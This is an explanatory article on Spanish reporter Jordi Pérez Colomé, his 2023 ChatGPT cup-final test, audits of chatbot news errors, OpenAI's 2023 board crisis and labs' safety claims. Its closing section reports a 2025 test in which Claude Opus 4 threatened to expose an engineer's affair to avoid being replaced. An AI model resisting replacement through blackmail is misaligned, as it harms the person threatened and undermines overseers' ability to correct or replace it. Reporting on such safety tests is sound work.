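# Jordi Pérez Colomé's reporting on OpenAI and the major AI labs

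## The reporter, his newspaper and his 2023 test of ChatGPT

Jordi Pérez Colomé is a Spanish journalist who covers technology for *El País*, a centre-left daily with one of the five largest circulations in Spain. Since 2023 his beat has included OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its main competitors. *El País* also publishes an English edition and has many readers in Latin America. Most of its readers will probably never open a technical document from an American AI company, so they learn about the company's warnings and business from reporters.

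Pérez Colomé covered politics before technology. According to CCCB's *Jordi Pérez Colomé* (2022), a biographical note from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, he has degrees in journalism and Italian philology and a master's in international relations. He directed the cultural review *El Ciervo* and in 2008 started a blog, *Obamaworld*, which he used to raise money from the public for reporting on the Arab Spring revolts. CCCB calls this the first crowdfunding of its kind in Spain. He won prizes for digital journalism in 2012 and 2014 and has taught at several universities.

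He also writes a weekly technology newsletter for *El País*, *La tecnología que cambia vidas* ("Technology that changes lives"). An undated entry in the Reletter directory includes his usual greeting, in which he tells subscribers that he writes about technology and its social consequences and, as almost always, "nada de aparatitos" (no gadgets). The entry lists four issues, with headlines about a man who makes strange Jesus Christs, a supposedly porn-addicted tribe in the Amazon, good news for parents and good news for people with arts degrees. These headlines fit the greeting, though four are thin evidence, and none mentions an AI company.

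His latest book, *El vuelco* (2026), has a similar slant. He and his co-author, the sociologist Sandra González-Bailón, argue that active minorities of people, more than the technology itself, determine what users of social networks see, believe and share. They say algorithms do radicalise people, but much less than the public thinks. González-Bailón took part in a large academic study of Facebook and Instagram carried out with Meta, which also develops AI. The book is about social networks and isn't a verdict on AI companies, but it does suggest that he is wary of stories that blame only the technology.

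### Four companies and four terms

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later, its board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and builds AI models partly for those services.

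A safety claim is a lab's public statement about how dangerous its AI is or how well it controls the danger. A commercial motive is a lab's interest in revenue, investment, market share or favourable rules. The two are hard to separate, because a lab that calls its next model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful. In 2026 the Catalan newspaper Ara reported that SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was aiming for a stock market valuation of $1.75 trillion, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public after it.

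Many safety claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some are about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### A cup final in the style of Umbral

Pérez Colomé (2023) told fellow journalists what he thought of ChatGPT in *La influencia de la IA en el periodismo será grande*, an essay in which none of these terms plays a part. The full headline means "AI's influence on journalism will be great, but nobody knows how much". The essay was published in July 2023 in *Cuadernos de Periodistas*, a magazine for journalists. It opens with an event at the bank Goldman Sachs for a planned memorial to fallen journalists. An executive closed the event by reading a poem that ChatGPT had written.

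For his test he used GPT-4, then the newest version. He asked for a summary of the 1989 final of the Copa del Rey, Spain's national football cup, in the style of Francisco Umbral, a columnist and novelist known for ornate prose. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph full of bullfighters and black widows, in which Real Madrid beat Barcelona and the Colombian midfielder Carlos Valderrama danced on the grass with his hair in the wind. Pérez Colomé rated the imitation so-so but was still astonished that a machine could do it at all.

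Real Madrid did win the cup that year, but against Valladolid. Valderrama never played for Real Madrid or Barcelona. Pérez Colomé admits that he didn't know this and believed ChatGPT's account until he spent five minutes checking it. A sports reporter, he adds, would have spotted the Valderrama error straight away. The error got past a professional reporter because the prose was fluent and he did not know the subject.

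Pérez Colomé kept asking. ChatGPT twice answered, with no sign of doubt, that the final was between Barcelona and Real Sociedad, and it made up two more results. Later answers had the right teams but the wrong date once and the wrong goalscorer four times. He then asked whether he could really use this in his newspaper, saying his boss would fire him if it was wrong. ChatGPT gave wrong information again, apologized for his situation and then advised him on how to look for another job.

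One football match is too small a test to give an error rate, but the repeated attempts showed that ChatGPT's answers changed while its tone stayed equally certain. A user who did not already know the result could not tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

Pérez Colomé suggests that the sources are to blame. A Google search for the 1989 final brings up a confusing mix of pages about two different seasons and about the Supercopa, a separate competition, and Wikipedia gives the result in a table, which a system trained on running text may handle badly. This is plausible, since Barcelona and Real Sociedad did contest a final in 1988 and at least one of the wrong answers looks like a mix-up of years, though it does not explain the reference to Valderrama.

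He argues that ChatGPT, as of 2023, writes Spanish without mistakes and summarises and edits accurately, which ought to worry people who do those things for a living. He also argues that it doesn't reliably distinguish true from false. He mentions that it invented academic papers and press articles, and once accused someone of a crime that had never taken place. He writes that a journalist could reasonably conclude from all this that the contraption is no use and carry on as before.

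He advises against it. He thinks it more likely that the errors will be solved, or will be a smaller problem for people who know how to use AI well. He gives little support for this beyond his account of why the cup final went wrong, and a good explanation of one error gives little reason to expect the others to go away. His practical advice, which does not depend on this forecast, is that each journalist should work out what makes up most of the job and how much of it a machine could already begin to do.

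His examples are a match report, the death of Mick Jagger and an online press conference. Every football match has data that software can turn into paragraphs. Jagger's life is documented on the internet. Anyone can transcribe a press conference automatically, ask for the highlights and get something close to a news item. He warns about errors, and about accidental plagiarism when many outlets have told a story in much the same words. He also lists smaller uses, such as cutting 200 words from an article, trying out headlines or finding people to interview. One of his students had found sources for her final project by asking ChatGPT.

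He predicts that AI will not eliminate newsroom jobs in 2023, a forecast that covered only about half the year, since the essay appeared midway through it. He bases the prediction on how slowly organisations change, not on any weakness in the technology. Google, Facebook and Twitter, he points out, all existed for years before they had their real effects. He thinks ChatGPT might move faster, but that employers would adapt more slowly, especially to something that could embarrass them in public.

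His other reason for calm comes from Madhumita Murgia, the AI editor of the *Financial Times*, whom he interviewed. Murgia told him that good journalism reveals things that nobody knew or that somebody was hiding. Language models "in their current form" cannot produce or discover anything really new, the argument went, because they predict the most probable next word from the text used to train them. That claim was about the models of early 2023 and does not carry over to those of 2026. Even in 2023, the fact that a model predicts the next word did not prove that it could not discover anything. The argument holds up better in a narrower form. Much of what reporters find out comes from people who have not yet told anyone, so it is not in any training text.

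Murgia expected AI to become useful for background research, summaries and headlines as it grew more accurate. Pérez Colomé adds that an editor can always check the machine's headlines, but after 500 acceptable ones the newspaper may stop checking.

### The errors since 2023

In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters produced the largest test of his forecast about errors, marking more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which ran the study with the BBC, reports that almost half the answers had at least one significant issue. DW, the German international broadcaster and one of the participants, puts that figure at 45%, with serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major factual errors in 20%. Only the last of these is really comparable with the wrong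 cup final. The EBU and BBC also found that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had dropped from 51% to 37% since an earlier study.

Tests from 2026 gave different results depending on what the testers asked. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots did better than the search engines. Huo (2026) adds in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the AI summaries above search results did worse. A false premise like this would have been hard for the version of GPT-4 in the cup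 final test.

In the same month, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models when they asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Full Fact had already published corrections, so a lack of accurate text cannot fully explain the errors. The title of another Full Fact report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, would suit Pérez Colomé's evening with the Copa del Rey. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A reporter with five minutes to check a name and a date would not catch these failures.

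So the errors have become less common but have not been eliminated. Pérez Colomé had expected them to become less of a problem for people who used AI well. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes something he did not quite foresee, which is that errors also matter less to people because they don't check the answers. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

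Evidence about use inside newsrooms is much weaker. KPMG's report on the Spanish media business, *Tendencias Sector Media 2026* (2026), cites a survey in which 47% of respondents said missing skills were slowing their organisation's transformation. The figure is not specific to newsrooms, but it is consistent with what he wrote about slow employers. Small uses are easy to find. For example, the trade site that carried Abu-Fadel's article illustrated it with a picture credited to ChatGPT. The owner of *El País* has signed an agreement with OpenAI.

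### ChatGPT in the Spanish press

Given that agreement, it is more noticeable that the 2023 essay names OpenAI only once. Near the end, Pérez Colomé explains that the news app Artifact can summarise articles because its developers connected it to OpenAI's engine. He treats the company as the maker of a tool, and does not discuss existential risk or ask what OpenAI hoped to earn from ChatGPT. Existential risk was in the news before he finished the essay, which mentions an announcement from late April. On 29 March 2023, more than 1,000 AI experts and executives had called for a six-month pause in training, citing a potential threat to humanity, and his colleague Manuel G. Pascual had covered the letter in *El País*. But Pérez Colomé was writing a few pages about newsrooms for people who work in them, so the omission does not show what he thought of the labs.

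Other Spanish journalists had raised the commercial side earlier. González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días*, collected 176 freely available articles containing the word "ChatGPT" that five newspapers published between 30 November 2022 and 9 March 2023. Of these, 47 came from *El País*. They took the first 106 statements of opinion from each newspaper, 530 in all, and sorted them by theme and speaker.

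| Theme of the opinion | All five papers | *El País* |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation and control | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| Limitations of ChatGPT | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| Capabilities of ChatGPT | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Effects on the technology industry | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Novelty | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Effects on education | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Effects on work | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Effects on journalism | 2.7% | 1.0% |

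*El País* gave more space than the other papers to what ChatGPT could do and to its effect on jobs, and somewhat less than most to regulation. A common opinion about the industry was that a war for control of AI had begun. On regulation, some speakers warned that competition could push companies into decisions that hurt users. The Spanish debate therefore included commercial motives within 100 days of the launch. The complaint that ChatGPT cannot tell true from false was also among the most frequent opinions, so Pérez Colomé's cup final example illustrated a problem his colleagues were already writing about.

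The figures on who voiced opinions are more relevant to how labs reach the public. In *El País*, article writers voiced 50.5% of the opinions, the highest share among the five newspapers, and representatives of technology companies voiced 16.1%. In *El Mundo*, its centre-right competitor, company representatives voiced 3.0% and foreign researchers 40.4%. González-Arias and López-García suggest that *El País* had enough technology specialists on its staff to speak with confidence. They decline to draw firm conclusions from the differences between papers, which is sensible with about a hundred statements from each.

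Andrés Ortega Garrido, of the University of Bergamo, studied *El País* alone in a chapter of Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury's *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024). His sample of 40 texts, about 40,000 words, runs from November 2022 to November 2023 and consists of 30 news stories, six opinion articles, three interviews and an editorial. He used software to find words and phrases that appear unusually often in these texts compared with a very large collection of Spanish web pages, then judged from the context whether each was positive or negative. Most were negative and concerned cybersecurity, disinformation and lost jobs. "Amenaza existencial" (existential threat) occurs twice, as does "amenaza para la humanidad" (threat to humanity).

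These counts are too small to show much. "Risk of artificial intelligence" and "advantage of artificial intelligence" each occur three times, and a single article could account for a phrase that appears twice. The sample is also odd, because Ortega Garrido describes it as nearly everything *El País* published on the launch, development and consequences of ChatGPT in its first year, yet González-Arias and López-García found 47 articles mentioning ChatGPT in the first 100 days alone. The five *El País* articles he quotes by date all appeared between 21 and 25 November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. That may be why "sin ánimo de lucro" (nonprofit) is among the recurring phrases.

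Neither study analyses Pérez Colomé's articles specifically. González-Arias and López-García do not name him, but their 47 texts could include some of his work, since their method groups opinions without identifying individual writers. Ortega Garrido does not cite him.

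## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Participants and journalists have since attributed the dismissal to a dispute over safety, a collapse of trust, or a struggle for money and power. The reason affects how far anyone should rely on OpenAI's safety claims, because the board was responsible for putting the company's mission ahead of its revenue.

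*El País* covered the crisis, but searches found no reports under Pérez Colomé's byline on it or on the inquiry, resignations and lawsuit that followed. He may well have written some. Without them, it is impossible to say which explanation he preferred or how he introduced effective altruism to his readers. The Spanish-language accounts discussed here are by other people.

### Four votes out of six

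When OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit and needed more money than donors would give, its leaders created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. That company controlled another, OpenAI Global, which took outside investment and capped what investors could earn. A holding company belonging to employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft, which had committed about $10 billion, had a minority stake, although Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the nonprofit as the full owner of the business that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit kept control despite these stakes. Its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of building AGI that "benefits humanity", and OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit.

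In October 2023 OpenAI was worth about $80 billion and was controlled by a six-person board that its shareholders could not vote out. Three directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University think tank; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a robotics engineer. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outsiders made up a majority of four. Four votes would not have been enough earlier in the year, before three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned and were not replaced.

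### Five days

Altman learned of his removal on a video call during the Las Vegas Grand Prix, a few minutes before the public did. The board announced it at 12:28 p.m. San Francisco time. The directors wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. They gave no example of what he had concealed. *Fortune* published *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) on its website twelve minutes after the announcement.

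Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause of Altman's removal was a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance" or anything related to the company's safety practices. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* lists the quoted words among that weekend's headlines.

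Investors immediately tried to get Altman back. Microsoft had received very little notice and had no seat on the board. Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, complained of "stunningly poor governance" at OpenAI. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman negotiated at the company's headquarters, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati intended to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. The directors still defended their decision. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* quotes a statement in which they cited Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency.

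Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new AI research team at Microsoft, which gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were probably loyal to Altman, but the crisis had also put at risk a deal that would let employees sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

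Late on 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nothing in the bylaws forced them to give in, but most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could move to Microsoft.

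### The story in Spanish

Most of the accounts published that week had to rely on a single vague phrase, and translation changed it slightly. El Cronista, an Argentine financial newspaper, quoted the board's statement at length and translated the accusation as "no siempre fue sincero" (he was not always sincere), which is close to the English. *Claves para entender el 'drama' de Open AI* (2023), published by the Ecuadorean site Primicias, said Altman lost his job because he "no era honesto" (was not honest). That wording suggests lying, whereas a person can fail to be candid just by leaving things out. Some of the former directors later accused Altman of lying, but nobody had published evidence of it at the time.

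Primicias, like *The Nation*, described the effort to reinstate Altman as a failure, but he returned soon afterwards. Primicias' *Al estilo Jobs en Apple, Sam Altman regresa a la startup* (2023) then compared him to Steve Jobs, who came back to Apple and rescued it, although Jobs had been away for more than a decade and Altman for less than a week. The comparison also makes the dismissal look like a mistake by people who failed to appreciate a founder, even though the investigation into his conduct had not yet begun.

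In *La IA, los accels y los decels*, a column for the Spanish site *El Español* on 22 November, Enrique Dans (2023) described the affair as part of a battle between "accels", who want to develop AI and sell AI products as fast as possible, and "decels", who want to slow down. He also called it a pathetic story of bad management, almost worthy of a soap opera. His criticism of the management has held up well, but the two camps fit the people involved less well. Altman had signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him, ran a company that sold access to chatbots.

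English-language reporters had more sources but did not agree either. Columbia Journalism Review summarised the competing theories at the time. One concerned Q*, a secret project that reportedly could do mathematics at about the level of a schoolchild. Some reports suggested that researchers had warned the board about it shortly before Altman was dismissed, but several sources then played down both the breakthrough and its role in the dismissal. Another was that the directors had fallen out among themselves, with Toner at the centre of the dispute.

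Reporters also heard much more from Altman's side than from the board, which kept quiet. Altman had the help of Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Chesky had sent a journalist negative information about the board. A journalist in Madrid or Quito could not have known this, but could see that the investors and employees were talking and the directors were not.

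### Effective altruism

The theory about Toner usually came with an explanation of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its supporters compare charities by how many lives they save for a given sum. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk, based on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If extinction also prevents a trillion future people from living, the expected loss rises by a million lives. On this reasoning, uncontrolled AI can deserve more attention than a disease that is certain to kill thousands. A common objection is that nobody knows the probability, so the conclusion depends on a guess.

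The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* argues that the dismissal makes no sense without this ideology, and that all the directors who carried it out had links to it. Toner did have a reputation as a leading figure in the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of a British charity that ran several of its projects, but the evidence is thinner for D'Angelo and Sutskever. An OpenAI spokesman had told the technology site VentureBeat that "none of our board members are effective altruists", but the Daily Beast did not accept this.

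A director's link to the movement is weak evidence of a motive, especially at OpenAI, where people had feared dangerous AI from the start. Anthropic's founders had left partly because they took the danger more seriously than Altman did. But Altman also spoke about it publicly, so a director who believed in existential risk did not necessarily oppose him.

Effective altruism seems to have played a part in a quarrel shortly before the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. Altman complained that it damaged the company. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI executives, in an online chat that included Sutskever, had discussed Toner and the need to shed the company's associations with effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, had just been convicted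 of fraud. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. If that is true, a disagreement about safety came first, but the directors were alarmed by the lying.

### Safety or candour

In a 2025 interview with Toner on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin suggested that people were less confused about the dismissal than they had been. Most of the clarifying information came out after the press had turned to other stories.

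In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation, which Altman had agreed to. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale judged that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

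This is the most direct support for the explanation that the board removed Altman over his candour, and it matches what Lightcap had written the day after the dismissal. Shear, who had no obvious reason to protect Altman, had also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the reason. But nobody outside the company can check the summary, because OpenAI released no written report, and people involved disagree about what directors who joined later learned of the findings. OpenAI also had good reason to want the matter closed.

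In May 2024, Toner said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" by Altman and provided screenshots as evidence. Taylor replied by pointing to the WilmerHale review. Toner had lost her board seat over the affair and had reason to defend her vote, but Altman's ownership of the fund, at least, is not in doubt, since OpenAI took it out of his name in 2024.

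Much of the supporting material came from Sutskever. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that he and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents for the board, including a list of Altman's alleged habits that began with lying. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots had come from Murati. He also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. This makes it less likely that he acted out of resentment at Altman's decision to reduce his role in October 2023, though that decision may have affected the timing.

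Sutskever's concerns about Altman are also part of the case that safety led to the removal. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* by Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees. She reports that Altman seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time, and that Sutskever told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The directors had already discovered a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules for reviewing models before release. Altman had not been open with them about this and other matters.

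Fortune (2025) repeats Hao's report that Sutskever told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." His stated reason was that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, not that AI would escape human control. The quotation shows how powerful he expected AGI to be, but it is weak evidence of why he voted to remove Altman.

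Toner's account also partly supports the safety explanation, because she said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A director who cannot trust what the chief executive says about safety checks has reason to worry about both safety and candour. WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with this if no particular product alarmed the board. On the evidence so far, lost trust explains the vote better, though safety is a large part of why the directors thought trust mattered. There is almost no evidence that they acted to stop a dangerous invention.

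The resignations of 2024 made the safety explanation more popular. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In October Miles Brundage, who advised on the company's readiness for AGI, left, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

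These departures show that people inside OpenAI seriously disagreed about safety. They are much weaker evidence about the board's reasons in November 2023, because some of those who left may have done so because the attempt to remove Altman had failed. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman. His statement is less convincing because the public learned in the same month that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares, and his critics accused him of lying about that too.

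Financial motives explain Altman's return better than his removal. Before he was dismissed, Altman had been seeking billions of dollars for an AI chip venture, and Sutskever and his allies objected to his use of OpenAI's name. This was a commercial dispute, but it is hard to find a financial reason for three outside directors to risk the company's value. Microsoft, the investors and the employees had obvious financial reasons to want Altman back.

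### Musk in court

Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and donated about $44 million to it before starting a rival, xAI. He sued in February 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charity's mission for profit. The case went ahead even after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, leaving the original nonprofit with 26% of a new for-profit company and Microsoft with 27%. Twelve former employees had asked the court to hear them, and one called Altman "a person of low integrity".

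The trial that began in April 2026 was a poor public test of whether OpenAI had put profit before safety. Musk was suing a competitor, and OpenAI had countersued, saying he was trying to slow it down for his own benefit. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investment broke any commitment. When Musk's lawyer asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had betrayed the mission or why the board had dismissed him.

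## Safety claims and commercial motives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit left open whether OpenAI had put profit before safety. Searches found no article or newsletter issue under Pérez Colomé's byline about any of the four labs from 2024 to 2026, so how he treated their safety claims in those years is unknown. Other journalists at *El País* and elsewhere wrote about the subject in Spanish.

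El País' *Claude, the ChatGPT rival shaking up AI and software*, from February 2026, may be by Pérez Colomé, but the version on Briefly, a site that summarises other outlets' articles, has no byline, so it can't count as evidence of his views. The article opens with Jorge Morell, a lawyer from Mallorca whose firm advises 400 technology companies in Spain and Latin America. It introduces Claude as an assistant who has spent two years at the firm, then explains that the assistant is a chatbot. Morell says that Claude writes precisely, while other AIs embellish their sentences. Claude drafts terms and conditions in five minutes, a job that takes a person two hours.

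The El País article treats Anthropic mainly as a business. Its opening blames an update to Claude's legal functions for wiping $1 trillion off the value of American software companies, and explains that Anthropic trains its model for specific tasks in companies. The only testimony comes from a satisfied customer. The article doesn't mention Anthropic's safety claims or why its founders left OpenAI. It calls them former ChatGPT developers, although they left before ChatGPT existed.

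In early 2026 the technology page of El País's English edition also listed one article on Donald Trump's order to end all government contracts with Anthropic and another on an investment round that had far exceeded the expected $20 billion. Both were accurate, but a reader who opened only one would have missed either that Anthropic had lost business over its principles or that investors were eager to fund it.

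The same page had a summary line about an unnamed company whose "red team" checks all its AI before launch and blocks a release if necessary. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The safety claim appears as fact, though outsiders can rarely confirm that such a team has ever stopped a product its employer wanted to sell. The article underneath may well have been more careful.

### The agreement with Prisa Media

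*El País* belongs to Prisa Media, which has its own financial interest in the subject. On 13 March 2024, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Prisa Media and the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Under the Prisa agreement, ChatGPT would show summaries of articles from *El País*, the business daily *Cinco Días*, the sports daily *As* and *El HuffPost*, with attribution and links to the originals. OpenAI would also use the articles to train its models. The announcement did not include a price.

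Readers could reasonably expect *El País* to mention this in its articles about OpenAI. It is unclear whether Pérez Colomé's reports do so, and his essay on ChatGPT came out eight months before the agreement. A disclosure would be just as relevant in an article about Anthropic, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, though few readers would think to look for one there.

The agreement is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't show any. Prisa's managers signed it, and a reporter may gain nothing from it. If OpenAI pays a fixed fee, a friendly article earns Prisa no extra money, and any pressure on the newsroom would probably be greatest when the agreement came up for renewal. Prisa also has conflicting interests, because links from ChatGPT can bring readers to *El País*, but a good summary can make them less likely to visit.

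Prisa has had a much more hostile relationship with Meta. It belongs to the association of Spanish news publishers that sued Meta over its use of personal data to sell advertising. In November 2025 a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay the publishers €479 million, and Meta said it would appeal. If the owner's money determined the coverage, *El País* would be kind to OpenAI and harsh to Meta. To test this, a researcher would have to compare the paper's articles from before and after March 2024 with each other and with coverage in newspapers that have no such agreement, though this would still miss articles that editors decided not to commission.

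The little evidence available does not suggest favouritism. Two years after the agreement, *El País* published the flattering article about Claude. It also published a reconstruction of what it called the "supposed" gold-medal performance by big technology companies in a competition for some 600 young people, apparently the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI was one of the two companies that had announced such a result, and *El País* complained in the summary on its technology page that the announcements overshadowed the contestants. The newspaper was arguably too sceptical here, because the Olympiad's own graders had confirmed the score of the other company, Google DeepMind.

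### Fear as advertising

The suspicion that labs profit from frightening people became much more common in April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos. *Claude Mythos el sistema de IA que no podemos usar*, an explainer from Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid, says Anthropic announced on 7 April that its new model beat the competition on practically every measure, and then said the model was too dangerous to sell. The worry was that Mythos programmed so well that hackers could use it as a weapon.

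*La IA Mythos enciende alarmas*, in Argentina's La Nación, asked whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos was well founded or a marketing trick. It pointed out that advertising its technology's astonishing ability helps Anthropic's business, and would make the company more attractive if it went public, as analysts expected. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is much the same boast as calling it the best in the world, but newspapers are more likely to repeat it.

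The decision had a fairly close precedent, although Fundación Pablo VI says it had no direct one in the technology industry. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, fearing that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI at the time. Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm that brought its makers a lot of attention, though its makers could answer that a cautious release is supposed to result in no harm.

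Outsiders could check the warning about Mythos more easily than the one about GPT-2. Nobody could say in 2019 how much disinformation GPT-2 would cause, but it is possible to confirm whether a piece of software has a flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies to look for flaws in their own programs, and it found real ones, so the warning about hacking had some basis. The warning was still good for business, since the companies that received early access included some of the largest potential customers.

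Invertia's *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al codigo abierto* (2026), a column on Enrique Dans's website, argues that American AI companies spent years presenting secrecy as security. Chinese companies then offered open models, which anyone can download and run, at far lower prices. According to Invertia, Silicon Valley discovered that the secrecy it had presented as a principle was largely a business model. OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Washington to act against certain Chinese models, citing intellectual property and security among other grounds.

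This accusation is more serious than that of seeking free publicity, because a rule against competitors could be worth far more than a week of headlines. But the security argument might also be right. Once a lab has published a model, nobody can take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. A company can gain from a restriction that the public also needs, as a seat belt maker does when the law requires seat belts. To judge the restriction, a reader has to know how dangerous the models are, which the company's motive doesn't show.

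Anthropic's defenders reply that its conduct has been expensive. Julia Pastor, who considers Anthropic unusual among AI companies, makes this case in *Tech-obsessed and deranged*, written for the Spanish financial publication The Corner. She recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unlimited access to Claude because it would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" and cancelled its defence contracts, and the government put it on a list of threats to national security.

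The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue to keep some limits, since a company that only wanted to look principled would probably have chosen a cheaper way to do it. It is weaker evidence about existential risk, because the dispute was over what the government could do with a model that worked as intended. The losses also turned out to be bearable, though Anthropic could not have counted on that in February. In June, del Castillo (2026) reported in *De liderar la revolución de la IA a ceder el trono* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was almost double OpenAI's, thanks to its programming tool Claude Code and its sales to companies.

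The Spanish newsletter Error500 defends Anthropic on different grounds. Its *Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así* (roughly, "Claude is a blackmailer because the world made him that way") thanks the company for constantly publishing worrying things its engineers find in Claude. In the best-known example, a test from 2025, the engineers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off, and did so 84% of the time in one version of the test.

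The engineers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not mean that Claude blackmails people in ordinary use. Error500 says that such publications harm Anthropic because most people read only the headline, but that they still contribute a lot to an informed debate. The publications also let outside researchers examine and criticise the test, which nobody can do with an executive's warning in an interview.

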